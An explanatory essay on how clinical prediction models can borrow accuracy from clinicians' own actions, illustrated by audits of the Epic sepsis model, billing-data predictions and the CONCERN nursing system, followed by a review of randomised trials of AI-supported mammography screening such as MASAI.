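Suppose a doctor thinks a patient looks worse and at 14:00 orders a blood test for lactate, which often rises in sepsis. The order enters the record, and at 14:15 a model that has learned that such orders often precede sepsis raises its estimate of the patient's risk. At 18:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that times the model against those criteria will record almost four hours' warning, although the doctor ordered the test 15 minutes before the model's estimate rose.

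The model can appear more accurate than the doctors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order the test for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. The doctors' orders alone have an AUC of 0.85. Suppose body temperature ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not 60% of the time, whether or not the doctor has ordered the test. A model that ranks patients first by the order and then by temperature has an AUC of 0.88. Before the doctors order any tests, the model has only the temperature, and its AUC is 0.60.

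This differs from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. The lactate order, by contrast, was in the record at 14:15. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that a check for leakage would therefore not detect this problem. The model is accurate, but only for patients whom a clinician is already investigating.

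Removing orders from the inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a worried clinician also measures blood pressure more often and at unusual times. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. The decision to test at that hour apparently predicted survival better than the result did.

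### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, an American company that sells medical record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model's inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, audited the sepsis model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score in each stay, first from all its predictions and then from only those before a cut-off. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that staff were planning treatment. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient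 met the criteria for sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | True positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment planning | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cut-off, the patients the model flagged were about as likely to have sepsis as patients picked at random. The AUC also differed by type of order, at 0.53 for predictions made before a blood culture order and 0.61 for those made before an order for fluids.

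Much of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 could be due to the earlier cut-off, which leaves less data and makes the task harder, so the fall does not measure how much the model relied on clinicians' actions. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, and the earlier cut-off could explain much of that fall as well.

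Taking the highest score probably also lowered the scores of patients with sepsis relative to those of other patients. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours, so the model had far more opportunities to give the others a high score by chance. This may be why the AUC was below 0.5. The audit is still good evidence that the model gave little useful warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, similarly found that the model's alerts came a median of 0 minutes before sepsis began.

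In 2022, Epic released a new version that each health system can fit to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They moved the cut-off from the time a patient met the sepsis criteria to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. The warning times in the table are for the cases the model detected when its threshold was set to detect 60% of all sepsis cases.

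| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before first order | Median warning before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The new version's performance hardly depends on predictions made after clinicians had acted. At Michigan, which took part in both audits, the AUC for predictions made before the first order was 0.47 for the old model and 0.80 for the new one, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

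Clinicians' judgement may still have affected the results through the definition of sepsis. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the patient counted as not having it, and a correct alert counted as a false alarm. So the study can't show whether the model finds the patients whom clinicians miss altogether. The alerts were also live, so some of them may have prompted the orders they appeared to predict.

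In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 for the same general definition of sepsis. The AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

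That result is less reassuring than it looks, because under this definition the researchers had already dated sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so the new cut-off cannot have removed many predictions. Lactate orders are not part of the definition, and when the researchers kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75.

Even this fall is hard to interpret, because a measure of how many flagged patients really have sepsis rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38. The rise suggests that sepsis was more common among the patients who remained in the comparison. If these were mostly patients ill enough to need a lactate test, they would be harder to rank whatever inputs the model used. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not get significantly worse when limited to predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the lactate result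 leaves that uncertain.

### Predictions from billing records

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can predict from clinicians' actions without any measurements of the patient. They used billing data from 42.9 million stays in 973 American hospitals. The bills list each test, drug and service, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For a patient with a heart attack, for example, the first day's bill might show two troponin tests, a chest X-ray and aspirin.

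The researchers gave a neural network the first day's charges, along with basic facts about the patient and the admission. They compared its AUCs with the best published results for models that used full medical records.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

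Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this performance close to that of the full records, and suggest that such models may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". For deaths, though, the billing model puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order, about twice the full-record model's 5%. The comparison is also rough, because the full-record models came from two hospitals with different patients. The billing model was at a disadvantage because it used data from only the first calendar day, which could be half an hour for someone admitted late in the evening.

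The charges don't isolate clinicians' suspicions either. A charge for a ventilator shows that the patient could not breathe unaided, which any observer could have recorded. The study shows that a model could get most of its accuracy from staff's actions, but not that the full-record models did. Its AUCs are most useful as a minimum standard, since a model that can't beat them has not been shown to add information beyond what staff already know.

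A model that relies on orders can also mislead the doctor who placed them. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still predicts a high risk because the test was ordered. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that a hospital could instead run such a model beside a second one that uses only the scan or the physiological data. Someone would then recheck any patient on whom the two disagree, since either the second model has made an error or the staff have overlooked something.

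### Using nurses' concern as a signal

CONCERN, an early warning system developed at Columbia University and partner hospitals, deliberately uses clinicians' actions as inputs. Nurses often notice that a patient is paler or slightly confused before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking the patient more often. Doctors rarely read the nursing record closely enough to notice the extra checks.

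*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) is the protocol for a trial of the CONCERN system. The system's model uses how often nurses record vital signs, comment on them and write notes, what the notes contain, and when nurses give drugs prescribed "as needed" or withhold a drug. The system shows the whole team a green, yellow or red mark for each patient. In earlier work on past records, the model predicted deterioration about as accurately as a standard score based on the vital signs themselves, but 42 hours sooner.

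The trial randomised hospital wards so that staff on only some of them saw the marks. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, among about 60,000 admissions to 74 wards, 0.55% of patients died in hospital on the wards with CONCERN and 0.95% on the others. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the average stay was also more than half a day shorter with CONCERN and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

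Transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common with CONCERN, although the protocol had listed unplanned transfers among the outcomes the system should reduce. Because fewer patients died with CONCERN, the more likely explanation is that doctors moved patients to intensive care in time to save them.

This is the best argument for using such data, because a model can be useful without having more information than clinicians do. It can pass one clinician's concern to another who can act on it. But the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not with an alert based on vital signs, so it doesn't show that nurses' behaviour is a better signal than the patient's measurements.

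Other trials give less reason for confidence in warning systems as a group. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled six trials of electronic surveillance and monitoring. For systems based on predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (interval 0.61 to 2.31), which is compatible with a large benefit or serious harm. The pooled trials had 13,716 observations, so they cannot have included CONCERN's roughly 60,000 admissions. The review also lists a correction to the CONCERN trial, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

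The signal may not transfer easily to other hospitals. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, notes that charting habits differ between hospitals, wards and even nurses on the same ward. On a hectic shift, a nurse may take the measurements on time but enter them much later. In the longer term, if nurses came to rely on a green mark and checked those patients less, the model would lose the information its predictions depend on.

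### Testing a model before clinicians act

Yang and colleagues propose a test, based on the approach Kamran and colleagues used, for models meant to warn of a problem before clinicians notice it. Before looking at the results, researchers choose an event in the record as a proxy for clinicians' recognition of the problem, such as the first note of a suspicion or the first order to investigate it. They then measure discrimination and calibration using only predictions made before that event, and repeat the analysis with other plausible events. They also have to decide in advance how to treat routine orders and patients for whom the event never occurs.

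The time at which a patient meets formal criteria for sepsis is a poor substitute for the time at which clinicians recognise it. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by the criteria. An alert four hours before that onset could therefore come three hours after a clinician would have wanted to treat. The real gap may be smaller, because sepsis is easier to recognise in a tidy survey description than on a busy ward.

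The weakness of the proposed test is that nobody records when a clinician becomes worried. A doctor may watch a patient for two hours before ordering anything, while a nurse takes extra readings that the model can use. The model would then pass the test while relying on staff concern. A CONCERN alert, for example, can come well before the doctor's first order but after the nurse's first suspicion. Routine orders cause the opposite error. If a hospital measures lactate in everyone with a fever, the order does not show that anyone suspected sepsis, and the proposed test discards predictions it should keep.

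Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter test for any claim that a model recognised a change before the staff did. Independent reviewers read the record up to each of several fixed times, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient had already departed from the expected course. For example, after an operation on the pancreas, the reviewers might answer "no" for 06:00 and "yes" for 12:00, and the surgeon might order a scan at 18:00. An alert at 14:00 would have come after the change was recognisable and four hours before the surgeon acted. If the alert came at 09:00, nobody could say whether the change was recognisable yet. An alert at 05:00 would have been a forecast, and its value would depend on how often such forecasts are right.

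This shows whether the model's prediction came before the recorded response, but not whether the surgeon had already suspected the problem. It also takes a lot of expert time. The proposal is a viewpoint article without data, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

### Models for people nobody is worried about

The problem is most serious in screening, where a model often has to work before any clinician suspects disease. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people will have a cancer diagnosis within a year. Doctors already suspect cancer in 60 of them and have ordered scans for those 60, as well as for 198 of the 9,900 people without cancer. A model that flags everyone with a scan order finds none of the 40 cancers that nobody suspects, which are the ones a screening programme is meant to find. It still has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would look excellent in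 a publication.

People whom nobody is worried about also have less data in their records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those in one of the most severe categories of illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients. A model developed on people with plenty of data may therefore be based mostly on people already under investigation, and it will have little data to use when a hospital applies it to everyone else.

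To test a record-based screening model, researchers could exclude anyone with a recent test or referral for the suspected disease and use only predictions made long before the diagnosis. The heart attack study took a more limited step by leaving out everything recorded after triage.

Programmes that examine everybody in the same way largely avoid the problem. In the Chinese pre-pregnancy checkups, for example, knowing that a test had been done revealed little, because testing was routine for every couple. The same is true of a mammogram taken because a woman has reached screening age. An AI system that reads only the image has no doctor's order to learn from, unless its developers also included mammograms taken because of a lump.

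## Randomised trials of AI in mammography screening

An AI system can be accurate on past mammograms without improving the programme that adopts it, because radiologists may use its advice poorly. Past mammograms also have selective labels, since a woman whom only the AI flags usually had no further tests at the time. A randomised trial compares what happens to women under two complete ways of running a programme, including the software, the radiologists, their discussions of doubtful cases and the decision to recall a woman for more tests.

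### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, with a median age of about 54, to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

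The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That makes 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, which is close to the 44% that the trial reported. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from giving most mammograms one reader instead of two, and does not show that radiologists read faster.

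The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening round. For a woman's last scheduled screening, the researchers counted cancers diagnosed in the following two years. Radiologists missed some interval cancers that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting them also reduces the problem of selective labels, because their symptoms lead to a diagnosis even if no radiologist recalled the woman.

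| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The differences in detection and sensitivity are statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers is not.

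### What non-inferiority means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. The researchers set a margin of 20% for the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI-supported reading was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. The results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

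Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, which is the widely reported 12% reduction. If AI had no effect, chance would still often produce a gap of 11 cases or more, because the standard error of the difference is about 13. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes it as non-significant.

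The same caution applies to the type of cancer. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were large or locally advanced (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These categories overlap, so the three differences are not separate pieces of evidence, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

At MASAI's rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. England's EDITH trial, which began recruiting in November 2026, will invite nearly 700,000, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will run for three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). England screens women every three years, which leaves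 more time for interval cancers to appear, so EDITH may be more informative than its size suggests.

The choice of margin is a value judgement, much like the choice of a threshold. A 20% increase in interval cancers would mean about one more for every 2,800 women screened. Whether that would be acceptable in return for 44% fewer readings depends partly on how short of radiologists a programme is.

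### Other breast screening programmes

The Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) applied two strategies to the same 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, mammograms that the AI classed as low-risk were accepted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

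The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use an AI-supported viewer, so the women were not randomised. The Danish programme in the table did not randomise women either.

| Programme | How the groups were formed | Cancers found per 1,000: with AI, without | Recalls or false alarms with AI | Reading work |
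|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | Randomised | 6.4, 5.0 | Same false positive rate | −44% |
| Spain | Same women, both strategies | 7.3, 6.3 | Recalls up 14.8% | −63.6% |
| Germany | Radiologists chose | 6.7, 5.7 | Recalls down 2.5% (not significant) | Not compared |
| Denmark | Not randomised | 8.2, 7.0 | False positive rate down from 2.39% to 1.63% | −33.5% |

In the Spanish trial, detection and recalls both rose by about 15%, so a recalled woman was about as likely to have cancer under either strategy. The rise in recalls was too large to meet the trial's non-inferiority standard. Using both strategies on every woman makes the comparison of detection precise, but it rules out a comparison of interval cancers, because a cancer that one strategy missed and the other found could not go on to become an interval cancer.

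The German figures depend on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, 6.4 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group, with 44.5 and 38.4 recalls per 1,000. Radiologists had tended to use AI for different examinations, and the software had tagged 59% of those in the AI group "normal", compared with 53% in the other group. Adjusting for this and for who read the images widened the gap in detection and removed the rise in recalls. Eisemann and colleagues ran a placebo analysis to look for remaining bias and found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so some of the 17.6% gain in detection could still be due to bias.

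*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a meta-analysis of 13 studies with 1.03 million screens, found no gain in cancer detection. The detection ratio was 1.01 (0.96 to 1.07), compared with 1.29 in MASAI. The meta-analysis included retrospective studies, in which a cancer that only the AI flagged often goes unconfirmed. This would push the ratio towards 1 and may explain part of the difference.

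AI can also be used to decide who gets a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms looked normal but whose AI risk scores were high. Researchers randomised them to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or no MRI. Over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had either an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. These rates correspond to only about 3 women in the MRI group and 17 or 18 in the other.

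MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000, so the women without MRI must have had at least that many, about 11 times the rate in MASAI's double-reading group. The AI score evidently identified high-risk women whom radiologists had cleared. But every woman in the trial had a high score, so the trial can't show whether the score identifies such women better than a radiologist or a measure of breast density would.

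### Colonoscopy

Trials of AI in colonoscopy, a screening test for bowel cancer, have also found higher detection. The software highlights possible growths on the video during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes two older randomised trials that measured the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share rose from 40.4% without the software to 54.8% with it in a trial of 685 patients, and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058.

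In the first trial, the gain was mostly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed or died of bowel cancer. The review also cites a before-and-after study in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. Other changes over time could explain the fall, but if it reflects a loss of skill, a short trial would overstate the benefit of AI to a programme whose doctors sometimes have to work without it.

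### Where the gain came from

Radiologists made the final decisions in both MASAI groups, so the trial does not show whether a radiologist or the model predicts better. It also added AI support and removed most second readings at the same time. To separate the effects of these changes, a trial would need further groups, such as one radiologist working without AI, or AI working alone.

Accuracy studies do compare the two directly, with mixed results. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system set to the same specificity as the first radiologist to read each mammogram detected 68.3% of cancers, against 68.6% for the radiologist. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, with specificities of 94.3% and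 95.2%. (Sensitivity is low for both because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared later.)

The difference in specificity does not account for the Google result. Discarding about one in six of the AI's flags at random would give it the first reader's false positive rate of 4.8%, and it would still detect about 45.6% of the cancers. A better threshold could only improve on that. But this compares the AI with a single reader, and screening programmes normally use two readers and a discussion when they disagree.

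A lower recall threshold alone is also unlikely to explain MASAI's higher detection rate. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, radiologists detected 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.1 with it, and 24.8% and 28.3% of recalled women, respectively, had cancer. The AI group therefore had about one more recall and about one more detected cancer per 1,000 women. If radiologists had simply recalled women more readily, fewer than the usual quarter of the additional recalls should have been cancers. However, radiologists could see the AI scores and may have lowered their threshold for women with a score of 10 while raising it for the rest.

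The trial also does not show whether AI gave radiologists new information or only directed their attention. In the German study, radiologists first read each mammogram without the AI's warnings. If they judged it normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists had already seen the images, so a second look at the right place may have been enough to find these cancers. Some of the 204 women might have been recalled anyway, because another radiologist also read each mammogram.

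An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's assessments more separate from the radiologists'. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result, and a high AI score was enough to send the mammogram to a group discussion. This arrangement performed better than conventional reading. Using AI in this way, or to assign second readers as in MASAI, can help even if radiologists are poor at combining its predictions with their own, as they seemed to be in the chest X-ray experiment.

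### Overdiagnosis and deaths

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The woman is treated unnecessarily, but neither she nor her doctor can tell. Each such cancer raises the detection rate in a trial, which makes the screening look more successful.

MASAI's reported sensitivities imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but it should have had about 76 fewer if all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next round. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, a gap of 65 that chance alone would seldom produce.

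Many of the 65 may be slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at a later round. Finding those early could save lives, or make no difference if treatment works equally well two years later. Others may be overdiagnosed. The higher sensitivity doesn't help to distinguish these possibilities, because sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% if AI had found the same 76 additional cancers and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93.

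The European panel thinks the additional cancers suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than those confined to the milk ducts (ductal carcinoma in situ), some of which never spread. But a small invasive cancer may also grow too slowly to cause harm.

The German results are more concerning. Detection of in situ cancers rose by 67.6%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval for that increase included no change. Among invasive cancers, AI was associated with 30% more lowest-grade cancers and 29% fewer highest-grade cancers, which tend to grow fastest.

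Later screening rounds could help to show whether AI is finding cancers earlier or causing overdiagnosis. If it mainly finds cancers earlier, fewer should remain for the next round and the two groups' totals should converge. An excess that lasted for many years would suggest overdiagnosis. This comparison works only if the control group continues without AI. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun using it, and if women in the control group now have AI-supported screening, overdiagnosis among them could also make the totals converge.

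None of MASAI's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer. Earlier detection could plausibly reduce deaths, but showing this would require many more women or much longer follow-up, because deaths are less common than diagnoses and often occur years later.

### Other software and other countries

MASAI tested one company's product on one type of mammography machine in one country. Science Media Centre Spain's expert adds that the radiologists had moderate to high experience and that the trial collected no data on race or ethnicity. The German study was broader, with 119 radiologists and equipment from five manufacturers, but it was not randomised.

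Even a single product changes between versions. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, which Norwegian researchers later compared with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to a second reader, but no more of those they miss.

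The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. Researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 new cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, and had to recalibrate the threshold because the mammograms differed from the earlier ones. A programme that copied MASAI's cut-off without checking it on local mammograms might assign second readers to far more women than planned, or to too few.
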